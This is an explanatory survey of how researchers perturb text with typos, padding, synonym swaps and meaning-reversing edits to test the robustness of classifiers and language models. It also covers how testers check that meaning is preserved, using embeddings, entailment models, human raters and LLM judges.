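BERT's tokenizer ignores extra whitespace, so doubled spaces, tabs, line wrapping and padding with spaces don't change the tokens BERT receives. A tester can therefore know without running these edits that BERT's predictions will stay the same. Other tokenizers do produce different tokens after such edits. In one of Tran's examples, doubling spaces lengthened a question from 7 tokens to 9.

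However, the number of added tokens is a poor predictor of the damage. In another of Tran's examples, replacing "of" with "off" left the number of tokens at 20, but the model still switched to a wrong answer. Tran picked these examples because the answers changed, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

### Severity and the share of items changed

Researchers measure severity in different units. Moradi and Samwald set a maximum of one to four edits per text. Kumar and colleagues set the share of characters to replace. Romanou and colleagues generate typos with a probability of 0.5 for each word and 0.5 for each character.

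The choice between a fixed number of edits and a fixed share of characters matters most when texts differ in length. One typo affects a tenth of the words in a ten-word question, but less than half a percent of those in an average IMDB review. Replacing 5% of the characters puts 65 typos into a 1,300-character review. A fixed number of edits therefore makes long texts look easy, while a fixed share keeps the density of errors the same.

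More edits usually do more harm, but the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of edits. The figures below are Moradi and Samwald's losses on TREC, in points, averaged across all their character edits.

| Maximum edits per question | RoBERTa | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 11.8 |

The first edit caused nearly all of RoBERTa's loss in accuracy. If each further edit had made the same fraction of the remaining correct predictions wrong, four edits would have lowered accuracy by about 52 points. Perhaps RoBERTa gets some questions wrong after one typo but can still answer others correctly after several. Many questions may also have received fewer edits than the maximum. A test at a single severity would have missed this pattern. Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of edits, and found that accuracy fell fairly steadily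 with more typos but irregularly with more padding.

Some edits leave many items unchanged because the rule finds nothing to edit. For this reason, Dhole and colleagues report a transformation rate, the share of texts that an edit actually changed. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, unchanged items can't contribute to a loss of accuracy. With a transformation rate of $r$,

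$$\text{overall drop} = r \times \text{drop on the changed items}.$$

One of the edits in NL-Augmenter changed about 1% of the SST2 sentences that Dhole and colleagues tested, and accuracy stayed the same. This is little evidence of robustness, because accuracy could have fallen by only about one point even if the model had misclassified every changed sentence. The same edit changed 21% of IMDB reviews, and the unchanged accuracy there is more informative. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy on the changed items alone.

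### Random seeds

A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. With the same program and settings, the same seed gives the same typos. A different seed may put the typo in "wonderful" instead of "in", which could matter a lot in a short review. A score from one seed reflects only one of many possible sets of typos, and running several seeds would show how much the score varies.

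Moradi and Samwald repeated their fine-tuning five times and found no significant differences between the runs. These repeats test whether the scores depend on the training run, but not whether they depend on where the typos are placed.

If the program sets the seed only once, at the start of a test, the edits to each text depend on all the texts before it, so removing one review can change the typos in every later review. Tran avoids this by resetting the random generator before each edit. The output then depends only on the text, the name of the edit, its parameters and the seed. Tran ran each edit 20 times with each of five seeds and got identical results for a given seed, apart from the edits that call a language model, which Tran excludes from this guarantee.

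Tran's tool resets its random number generator for each text, and the default seed is zero. If the tester never changes it, the program starts from the same random numbers every time. Depending on how the rule uses them, the edits may keep landing in similar places, such as near the end. Giving each item its own seed, such as its number in the dataset, avoids this and is just as easy to repeat.

### Combining edits

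Real messages often contain several kinds of error at once, so testers sometimes apply one edit after another. The order can change the result. In Tran's example, capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld". Merging first gives "helloworld", which then becomes "Helloworld". For two edits $T_1$ and $T_2$, in general,

$$T_2(T_1(x)) \neq T_1(T_2(x)).$$

An edit can also undo an earlier one or block a later one. Lower-casing a text after capitalizing random letters removes the capitals, and a program that looks up common misspellings won't recognize a word that already has a random typo. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of edits on the language model Qwen3-8B, checking that the second edit didn't overwrite the first, and the order still affected the model's accuracy. Someone repeating a test therefore needs to know the order of the edits as well as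 which ones were used.

### Which part of the input to edit

With a prompted model, the tester has to decide whether to edit only the review or also the instruction and the list of answers. If the program misspells "positive" in the list, the model may copy the misspelling, and the scoring program may reject a correct answer. Such a test partly measures how the model handles damaged instructions.

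In the multiple-choice examples from *perturber*, Tran edited only the question and left the answer options unchanged. Romanou and colleagues also protect parts of the question. Their program keeps typos out of equations, because a wrong symbol could change the problem. The position of padding needs similar care, because five quotation marks at the end of a review may be in the middle of the prompt if the instruction comes after the review.

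When a task compares two texts, editing one is a different test from editing both. Dhole and colleagues edited only the first question of each pair when they tested a model that detects duplicate questions. Misspelling one question makes it look less like the other, so the model may classify them as different for that reason alone. Making the same typo in both might be an easier test.

### Five collections of edits

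The collections from 2021 set out most of the basic edits. The two from 2026 were designed for prompted language models.

| Collection | Contents | How testers set the amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moradi and Samwald (2021) | Seven edits to characters and seven to words, with none to spacing or layout | A maximum of one to four edits per text | Character edits rarely change the meaning, so nobody has to check each text |
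| TextFlint, by Gui and colleagues (2021) | 80 edits for English and Chinese, plus 6,903 ready-made edited datasets | A settings file with default values | Automatic scores can filter out unacceptable texts |
| NL-Augmenter, by Dhole and colleagues (2021) | 117 edits, and 23 filters that select part of a dataset | Code that each contributor wrote separately | Tags can help testers find suitable edits |
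| Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues (2026) | Word manipulation, padding, added context and paraphrases | Published default settings | An edit is valid if the expected answer and the information needed for it survive |
| perturber, by Tran (2026) | 68 edits in 11 families | Parameters and a seed for each edit | Each team chooses the edits that suit its own test |

Tran's largest family has 15 word-level edits, including typos, splits, merges and synonyms. Another 11 edits change individual characters, and six change layout. Six more swap equivalent conventions, such as straight and curly quotation marks, and three add padding. Most of the rest involve paraphrases, added context, reordered information or machine-readable descriptions of data. A "control" family returns the text unchanged as a baseline.

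These collections put similar edits under different headings. Moradi and Samwald call a neighbouring-key typo a character-level edit, Romanou and colleagues put typos under word manipulation, and Dhole and colleagues label theirs "morphological", a term that normally refers to the structure of words. Romanou and colleagues group extra spaces with typos, while Tran puts doubled spaces under layout but longer runs of spaces under words. Average scores for "word-level edits" in two papers may therefore cover quite different edits.

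### When the same name means different edits

Even edits with the same name can differ. At their lowest setting, Moradi and Samwald make one typo in a ten-word question. Romanou and colleagues' default settings would put typos in about five of those words, possibly with several wrong letters in each. If one model loses 3 points on the first test and another loses 8 on the second, we can't tell which handles typos better.

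Removing stopwords is a starker example. The accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on raw TREC questions fell to 48.8% when Miyajiwala and colleagues applied the basic clean-up and removed stopwords from the questions. Common stopword lists include "who", "where" and "how", which often reveal the question's type. Tran's version keeps question words, so it would probably reduce accuracy much less. A reader who knew only that both teams had "removed stopwords" might wrongly conclude that one model was far more robust.

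Tran argues that such discrepancies arise because each team writes its own version of the edits, and offers the catalogue as a common source. Two teams that use the same version of the tool with the same text, edit, parameters and seed should get the same result. Tran compared the tool's output when run inside another program with its output over a network, and the two matched in all 378 cases. The catalogue also has an optional set of ten edits that run Romanou and colleagues' original code, so researchers can check the rewritten versions against it.

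Tran's tool solves the problem of definitions if other researchers adopt it, but it can't make older scores comparable. Teams can still choose different edits, severities, datasets and parts of the prompt, and Tran deliberately doesn't prescribe a standard selection. Tran corrected two defects while testing the tool, and it may change again, so papers should state which version they used. Publishing the edited texts, as Gui and colleagues did, would remove most of the remaining doubt about what a model received, although developers might later train new models on them.

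## How evaluators check that meaning is preserved

Suppose a tester edits 1,000 film reviews, and the edits reverse the sentiment of 300 of them. A perfect classifier will change its answer on those 300 and score 70% against the old labels. A classifier that got every original right and gave the same answers after the edits would score 100%, so the test would rank the worse classifier first.

The cost is similar for imperfect classifiers. In a task with two labels, let $q$ be the share of items whose correct label the edit reverses, and let $a$ be the classifier's true accuracy on the edited texts. If the classifier is equally accurate on reversed and unreversed items, its measured accuracy against the old labels is

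$$m = a(1-q) + (1-a)q.$$

Suppose a two-class classifier has accuracy $a$ on the edited items, and the edit reverses the correct label on a fraction $q$ of them. If accuracy is the same on reversed and unreversed items, scoring against the old labels gives a measured accuracy of $a(1-q) + (1-a)q$. The second term appears because a wrong answer on a reversed item matches the old label. With $a = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, the measured accuracy is 66%. With $q = 0.01$ it is 89.2%, so a few bad labels lower the measured accuracy only slightly. The tester therefore needs to know roughly how large $q$ is for each edit.

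### Edit distance and embedding similarity

The easiest check is to limit how much of the text may change. BERT-Attack, a program that replaces words to fool a classifier, may replace at most 40% of the words in a text. This limit does little to preserve meaning when one word decides the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed people short reviews in which attack programs had replaced up to 40% of the words, and found no correlation between the amount of change and how often people gave a review its original label.

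A second automatic check compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or a sentence, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Testers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

and discard any edit that scores below a threshold.

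Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so ordinary word embeddings can give "good" and "bad" similar vectors. "Counter-fitted" embeddings correct this by pushing antonyms apart. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how well similarity in such embeddings separates real synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 against antonyms but 0.63 against words that are synonyms only in some other sense of the original word.

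Sentence embeddings were worse at detecting changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in news stories and measured the similarity to the originals with a popular model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when the replacements were common words chosen at random, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80. Many attack programs set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

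Similarity scores are still useful. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate 400 word replacements in context. Replacements with higher word or sentence similarity were more likely to pass. A threshold can remove many of the worst edits, but an edit that clears it may still be bad.

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between their original and edited questions, which they cite as evidence that their edits preserve meaning. They used a newer encoder than Chiang and Lee did, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the score is weak evidence, because two texts that share nearly all their words will usually score high even when the words that differ change the meaning.

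### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. If the original and the edited version entail each other, they have the same meaning. Evaluators can check this with a model trained to recognize entailment.

An entailment check has to run in both directions because an edit can lose information. "Kate Winslet is wonderful in this film" entails "Someone is wonderful in this film", but not the reverse. Checking entailment should also catch antonyms and deleted negations, which sentence embeddings tend to miss. Like other checks of meaning, it is stricter than necessary for testing sentiment classifiers, and it is hard to apply to questions, which aren't true or false.

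The larger problem is that the checker is itself a text classifier. Dhole and colleagues' character-level edit sharply lowered one entailment model's score, and a tester who used that model to check typos would probably reject many harmless ones. Wording edits can cause errors in entailment models too. Morris and colleagues used TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program, to attack BERT models trained on two entailment datasets, and changed about 95% of the predictions they targeted. Many of those swaps probably altered the meaning. But after the researchers tightened the program's rules to exclude most bad swaps, it still succeeded in 7% of attempts on one dataset and 15% on the other.

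### Asking people

People can understand a sentence despite a typo and notice a missing "not", so evaluators usually judge automatic checks against human ratings. Those ratings depend heavily on the question the raters are asked.

Morris and colleagues point out that several earlier studies asked people how "similar" two texts were. A rater can reasonably call two long reviews similar when they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the verdict. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed that an edit should pass only if its average rating is at least 4. Hauser and colleagues showed raters a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted, because they suspected that raters given two long documents wouldn't bother to look for the difference.

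For part of their study, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to label a review as positive or negative without showing them the original. This directly measures whether the label stayed the same, and it stops raters from using the original to correct the edited text. For example, anyone who sees the original "now worth seeing" above the edited "not worth seeing" can guess that "not" is a typo.

The drawback is that people make labelling mistakes even on unaltered text. In the same study, they gave unaltered reviews the dataset's label only 88.8% of the time. A tester who relabels only the edited texts would blame the edits for errors that people would have made anyway.

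### How synonym-substitution programs choose words

Most of the human audits concern programs that swap words for supposed synonyms. These programs differ in detail, but they typically work as follows:

1. For each word in a text that the classifier labels correctly, make a list of candidate replacements.
2. Rank the words by their importance to the classifier's prediction.
3. Starting with the most important word, try the candidates and discard any that fail the program's checks, such as a similarity threshold.
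4. Keep swapping words until the prediction changes or the candidates run out.

The attacks differ mainly in the first step, choosing candidate replacements for a word. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense. TextFooler takes the 50 nearest neighbours of the word in a counter-fitted embedding. BERT-Attack and BAE use a BERT model to predict which words would fit in that position.

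Each source of candidates can supply words that change the meaning. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS doesn't check which sense the text uses. In Chiang and Lee's example, "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend", which is a fair replacement, but also "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend". BERT can predict a word that reads fluently but means something different, such as "cold" in place of "good" in "the food was good".

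Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories while attacking a BERT classifier. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the story. Another 75% were synonyms in some other sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word. A program decided which sense each original word had, and such programs make mistakes, so the true share of good replacements could be higher.

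The other sources of replacements looked even worse. Lists of 30 candidates from the counter-fitted embedding contained an average of 0.22 WordNet synonyms in the right sense, and two BERT-based methods averaged 0.08 and 0.14. These lists had not yet been filtered, and WordNet doesn't contain every acceptable replacement. Still, the later checks would need to be very good to remove so many poor candidates, and Chiang and Lee's tests of embeddings suggest that they aren't.

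### What the audits found

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well reviews kept their meaning after being altered by TextFooler or by GeneticAttack, which searches for word swaps by imitating natural selection. TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the proposed minimum of 4. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity to 0.90 and its minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker.

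| Dataset | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappeared when the bad swaps were removed, but some of it was real. For example, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive when "film" became "films". Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds also reject many swaps that people would accept. If so, a perfect filter would leave success rates somewhat above those in the last column.

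Hauser and colleagues audited four programs. For each one, crowd workers rated how well the new words preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. They judged 100 replacements from the two words alone and another 100 with the surrounding text. PWWS's average rating fell from 3.83 to 2.70 when raters could see the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that its synonyms often have the wrong sense. TextFooler's average fell only from 3.88 to 3.47.

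Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks preserve meaning. If a share $v$ of individual swaps is acceptable, and swaps are independent, all $i$ swaps in an attack are acceptable with probability $v^i$. For TextFooler, $v$ was about 0.24, which gives 6% for attacks with two swaps and 1.4% for those with three. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

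That conclusion depends on an assumption of independence, which they acknowledge is false. They argue that the error makes their estimate too generous to the attacks, partly because people are less forgiving of a sentence with several changes. But if bad swaps cluster in certain texts, more of the remaining texts will be free of them, which could make the estimate too harsh on the attacks.

A text with one bad swap may still keep its label. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this with 378 people and nine attack programs, including all four that Hauser and colleagues studied. Each person labelled five altered reviews and five unrelated originals, one at a time in random order. The two studies used partly different datasets but ranked the four programs in the same order.

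| Program | Swaps rated above 5 out of 7, in context (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews that people labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| None (original reviews) | | 88.8% |

People rejected about three quarters of TextFooler's word swaps, but they labelled the altered reviews almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the rejected swaps apparently garble a review without changing its sentiment. For a sentiment benchmark, labelling accuracy matters more than how many swaps people accept. BAE does poorly on both measures, with labelling accuracy close to the 50% people could get by guessing, even though it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936.

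Across all nine programs, people gave 71.9% of altered reviews the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues report this as 28% of the attacks changing the class, but that figure includes ordinary rater error, which the formula at the start of this section can separate out. If raters are as accurate on altered reviews as on originals, then $a = 0.888$ and $m = 0.719$, so $q$, the share of reviews whose label was reversed, is about 22%. Alternatively, the programs may have reversed no labels but made about 44% of the reviews so confusing that people had to guess. Both probably happened to some extent. These averages also weight light and heavy alterations equally, so they don't show how often each program fails in normal use.

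The largest effort of this kind was *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark by Boxin Wang, Chejian Xu and colleagues. They applied 14 attack methods to GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes sentiment and entailment. About 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or were ambiguous enough to mislead human annotators as well. The team used human checks to select examples for the benchmark.

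These audits nearly all concern word-substitution methods from 2018 to 2021, and their failure rates shouldn't be applied to typos, spacing changes or paraphrases by recent language models. One reason is that attack programs select for bad edits. They keep an edit only if the prediction changes, and reversing the meaning is a good way to change an accurate classifier's prediction. Suppose a program tries 1,000 swaps, of which 50 reverse the correct label. The classifier correctly changes its answer on those 50 and wrongly changes it on 50 others. Then 5% of the swaps are invalid, but so are half of the successful attacks. A benchmark that applies random edits and keeps all of them doesn't have this problem.

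### Two checks from 2026

Newer benchmarks use language models as judges, which lets testers check thousands of pairs cheaply. Romanou and colleagues gave GPT-5 the original and edited versions of multiple-choice questions and asked whether the edit had changed or removed anything so important that the old answer was no longer reliable. They tested 100 questions for each combination of six benchmarks and four edits (typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words), 2,400 in total. GPT-5 flagged five failures, for a preservation rate of 99.8%. Some came from breaking up phrases such as "greater than" or deleting "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities.

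The paper's main text describes the judge as covering every type of edit, but the appendix gives results only for these four, which Romanou and colleagues chose as the riskiest. They left out padding on the grounds that it doesn't change the words of the question.

Three experts also judged 35 questions for each combination, and their answers suggest that GPT-5's 99.8% preservation rate is too high. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 94.0% of these questions. If it flagged as small a share of them as it did of the full sample, almost all the disagreements must be over questions that GPT-5 passed and the experts considered damaged, and the experts' own preservation rate would be about 94%. The experts also agreed with one another only 89.2% of the time, which would be impossible if each had found fault with just 0.2% of the questions.

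Claude Opus 4.5 answered 78.6% of the clean questions correctly and lost an average of 4.3 points to typos. If typos had damaged 0.2% of the questions, the damage would explain almost none of that loss. If they had damaged 6%, it could explain all of the loss, since it could lower the score by up to 4.7 points. The actual effect may be smaller because a model can sometimes pick the right option from a damaged question, and typos may not be the edit that did most of the damage.

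Tran used a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, to validate *perturber*. The judge classified each of 313 pairs of texts as having the same meaning or not. The table gives the share of pairs it classified as having the same meaning.

| Group of edits | Judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Formatting, equivalent conventions and padding | 1.00 |
| Word-level edits | 0.74 |
| All edits meant to preserve meaning | 0.67 |
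| Control: edits that change the content | 0.15 |

The control is valuable because without it, a judge that approved everything would look excellent. However, some of Tran's control edits insert new instructions into the text, which should be easier to spot than a missing "not". The judge also approved 15% of the control edits.

Word-level edits scored much higher for preserving meaning in Brittlebench (99.8%) than in *perturber* (0.74), partly because the judges had to answer different questions. Putting "I'm really eager to know" before a question about the capital of France doesn't affect the answer, so the edit passes Romanou and colleagues' test. A judge looking for the same message could reasonably reject it, and Tran reports that edits of this kind scored low. Deleting stopwords can also leave the answer unchanged even if the sentence loses some of its sense.

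The two studies also used different sets of edits and different models as judges. Tran's word-level family includes synonyms, stretched words and confusions such as "their" for "there", while Romanou and colleagues checked only four edits. Most importantly, Tran's 313 pairs come from only six original texts, which leaves four or five pairs per edit. Tran describes this as a demonstration that the method works, and the scores shouldn't be treated as evidence of more than that.

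### When the judge is wrong

*perturber* shows signs of errors in both directions. Some of Tran's character edits, such as Cyrillic look-alikes and invisible spaces, change nothing that a reader can see, but the judge gave the character family a low score. Tran treats the low scores as expected and as evidence that the judge can discriminate. But the correct verdict on an invisible edit is "same", so the low score is partly the judge's mistake. Like the models that the benchmark tests, the judge reads tokens, and the same edits can mislead it.

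The opposite error may appear in one of Tran's published examples. An edit meant to reorder the information in a task turned a question beginning "What is the capital of France" into one beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge called them the same. The paper cuts off the second question there, so a reader can't check the verdict, but it is hard to think of an ending that would make "Paris" the natural answer. Tran chose the examples from pairs the judge had approved, so this one doesn't show how common such errors are.

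In case the judge approves texts merely because they look alike, Tran's tool reports, alongside each verdict, how much the edit changed the characters. The median change ranged from 13% for character edits to 52% for rewrites by a language model. Tran calls this measure nearly independent of the verdicts, but their rank correlation is −0.37. Taking three verdicts for each pair also adds little, because Tran set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its output nearly the same each time.

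A judge that sees both versions of a question has an easier task than the model under test, which sees only the edited one. As the judge, GPT-5 could use the clean question to work out what a misspelt one was meant to say. When Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the edited questions alone, typos lowered its score more than they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's. A judge that compares both versions can therefore approve a question that nobody could answer from the edited version alone.

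Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write and to judge their paraphrases. This is risky because a model that wrongly treats two phrases as equivalent when it writes is likely to make the same mistake when it judges. To reduce this risk, they also had three experts in AI rate the paraphrases on a scale from 1 to 5. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o's rating matched the experts' rounded average in 83% of cases, but the rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was only moderate, at 0.45.

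High agreement can be misleading when nearly everything passes. Two raters who each approve a random 95% of items, without reading them, will agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so the careless raters score zero. On the paraphrases, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was 0.78 among the experts and 0.68 between GPT-4o and the experts. The experts' sample included about 5% deliberately bad paraphrases, to make sure that they used the whole scale. This is good practice, but easy items can raise kappa, so testers should also report agreement without them.

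### A checking protocol

These studies suggest a procedure that a small team could follow:

1. **Sample each edit separately.** Take about 100 texts that the edit actually changed, from each dataset. If raters find no failures among 100 texts, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. With 35 texts, the limit is about 8%.
2. **Keep the raters blind.** Mix edited texts with unrelated originals, and don't tell raters which are which. No one should see both versions of the same text.
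3. **Relabel from scratch.** Ask for the task's own label, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Compare the results with those for the originals, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the edit. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid crowd workers £3 for a questionnaire that included five edited and five original texts, so three labels for each of 100 edited texts would cost about £180.
4. **Include a negative control.** Add some texts with small changes that do reverse the label, such as a deleted "not". If raters or a judge miss these, their approval of the other edits means little.
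5. **Test any language-model judge against the human labels.** Count the harmless edits it rejects as well as the harmful ones it passes. The judge shouldn't be the model that wrote the edits or one that the benchmark will test.
6. **Report the results for each edit.** Give the share of labels that survived, the raw agreement and kappa. An average over all edits can hide one that ruins a fifth of its texts among nine that do no harm.

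## Tests in which the correct label changes

A classifier that labels every review "positive" passes any invariance test, but its 50% accuracy on a balanced, unperturbed test set reveals the problem. Invariance tests and clean accuracy can both miss a subtler failure. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews containing "horror" are usually negative and reviews containing "romantic" are usually positive. It may do fairly well on ordinary reviews, and typos in other words won't change its predictions. But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" won't change them either, even when it changes the correct label, and a tester who only makes edits that preserve the correct label won't discover this.

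### The paired design

A paired test applies two separate edits to each item $x$. A formatting edit $T$ should not change the classifier's prediction $f(x)$, but a small meaning edit $M$ should. In "Kate Winslet is wonderful in this film", $T$ might change "wonderful" to "wonderfull" and $M$ might change it to "dreadful". The tester then compares how often each edit flips the prediction. Ideally, $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ and $f(M(x)) \neq f(x)$ for every item.

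In this example with invented numbers, classifiers A and B both label 1,000 reviews correctly before any editing. The only labels are "positive" and "negative". The other rows are for comparison.

| Classifier | Flips on formatting edits | Flips on meaning edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| B | 6% | 85% | 79 points |
| Always "positive" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
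| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

An invariance benchmark would rank A first, with 20 errors to B's 60. But A misses 700 of the 1,000 edits that change the correct label, while B misses 150. Over all 2,000 edited reviews, A makes 720 errors and B makes 210. A would make fewer errors than B only if the test set had at least 14 harmless edits for every one that changes the label.

The difference between the two rates is a useful summary because it is zero for any classifier whose predictions change equally often under both kinds of edit. The separate rates still matter, since a buyer whose customers make many typos may care more about one than the other. With more than two labels, the tester also has to check that the new prediction is correct.

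### CheckList's three kinds of test

CheckList combines invariance tests with two other kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled sentences that all require one skill, such as understanding negation. Testers usually generate the sentences from templates. For negation, a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences. A directional test edits existing texts and specifies how the prediction should change.

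Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three on the same sentiment models. The table shows the share of cases each model failed on their typo test and on three negation tests.

| Test | Expected result | Three commercial services | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | No change | 5.6–10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8–54.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
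| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 90.4–100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4–100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

BERT and RoBERTa perform almost equally well on typos but differ by 78 points in the third row. The typo figures slightly understate failures, because a changed label counted as a failure only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1.

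The change in subject matter seems unlikely to be the main cause of the negation failures, even though BERT and RoBERTa were trained on film reviews and the test sentences are about air travel. On short sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", BERT failed 0.0% of cases and RoBERTa 0.2%. BERT also correctly labelled 91.5% of the film reviews containing a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%. Real reviews probably contain enough other clues that a model can often get the label right without working out what the "not" applies to.

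A program that gives every input the same score can pass some directional tests, just as it can pass invariance tests. In one directional test, Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets and counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 34.6% of the time, but a program with a constant score would have passed. A program like this fails a directional test only if the test requires the prediction to change.

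Duplicate question detection allows a nearly paired test, in which almost the same edit can either preserve the correct label or change it. When researchers changed a name in both questions, which should not affect the label, BERT and RoBERTa wrongly changed their predictions in about a tenth of cases. When they changed the name in only one question, so that the two were no longer duplicates, the failure rates rose to 35.1% for BERT and 30.1% for RoBERTa.

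People may not think of such tests unprompted. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without CheckList mostly tested robustness and vocabulary, and none tested negation. This group found an average of 2.2 problems they considered worth investigating, compared with 5.5 for participants who had a list of capabilities to test and 6.2 for those who also had templates.

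### Contrast sets

Templates produce clean but artificial sentences. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses real test items instead. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small changes by hand that usually altered the correct label. They didn't consult a model while editing, to avoid targeting one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes.

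A contrast set $C_i$ consists of an original item and its edited versions. The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every } x \in C_i\right].$$

They built contrast sets for ten datasets, four of which involve choosing a label for a text.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, edited | Consistency |
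|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES | Which of two events happened first | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

BoolQ's consistency score isn't comparable with those of the other datasets, because its sets contain an average of nearly five edited versions each and the model has to get all of them right.

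The IMDB figures also show how often BERT gave a review the same label after an edit reversed its sentiment. There are two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, so a model that gets exactly one version right must have given both the same label. BERT was right on only the original for about 16% of reviews (93.8 − 77.8) and on only the edited version for about 6% (84.2 − 77.8). It therefore kept its label on roughly 22% of reviews, which is more than the 9.6-point fall in accuracy suggests.

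People found the edited reviews about as easy to label as the originals. Gardner and colleagues labelled at least 100 pairs, with nobody judging their own edits, and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. They warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that failing one reveals a problem, but a model that passes may still make errors on edits that nobody wrote.

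### Counterfactually edited reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected enough similar edits for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This yielded 1,707 edited reviews for training and 488 for testing.

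| Model | Trained on originals: accuracy on originals | Trained on originals: accuracy on edited | Trained on edited: accuracy on originals | Trained on edited: accuracy on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (weighs individual words) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. Its word weights help explain why. They were positive for "romantic" and negative for "horror", and an editor who reverses a review's verdict has no reason to change the film's genre. BERT's accuracy dropped far less. Training it on 19,000 original reviews raised its accuracy to 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on edited ones, but barely narrowed the gap.

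### Scrambled word order

A third test for missed changes destroys the meaning instead of reversing it. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021), Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar applied nine such edits, including shuffling a text's words so that no two original neighbours stayed together. Crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences meaningless. RoBERTa still kept its original label for 84.8% of shuffled film reviews, where chance would be 50%, and for 79.4% of MNLI pairs with a shuffled second sentence, where chance would be 33%.

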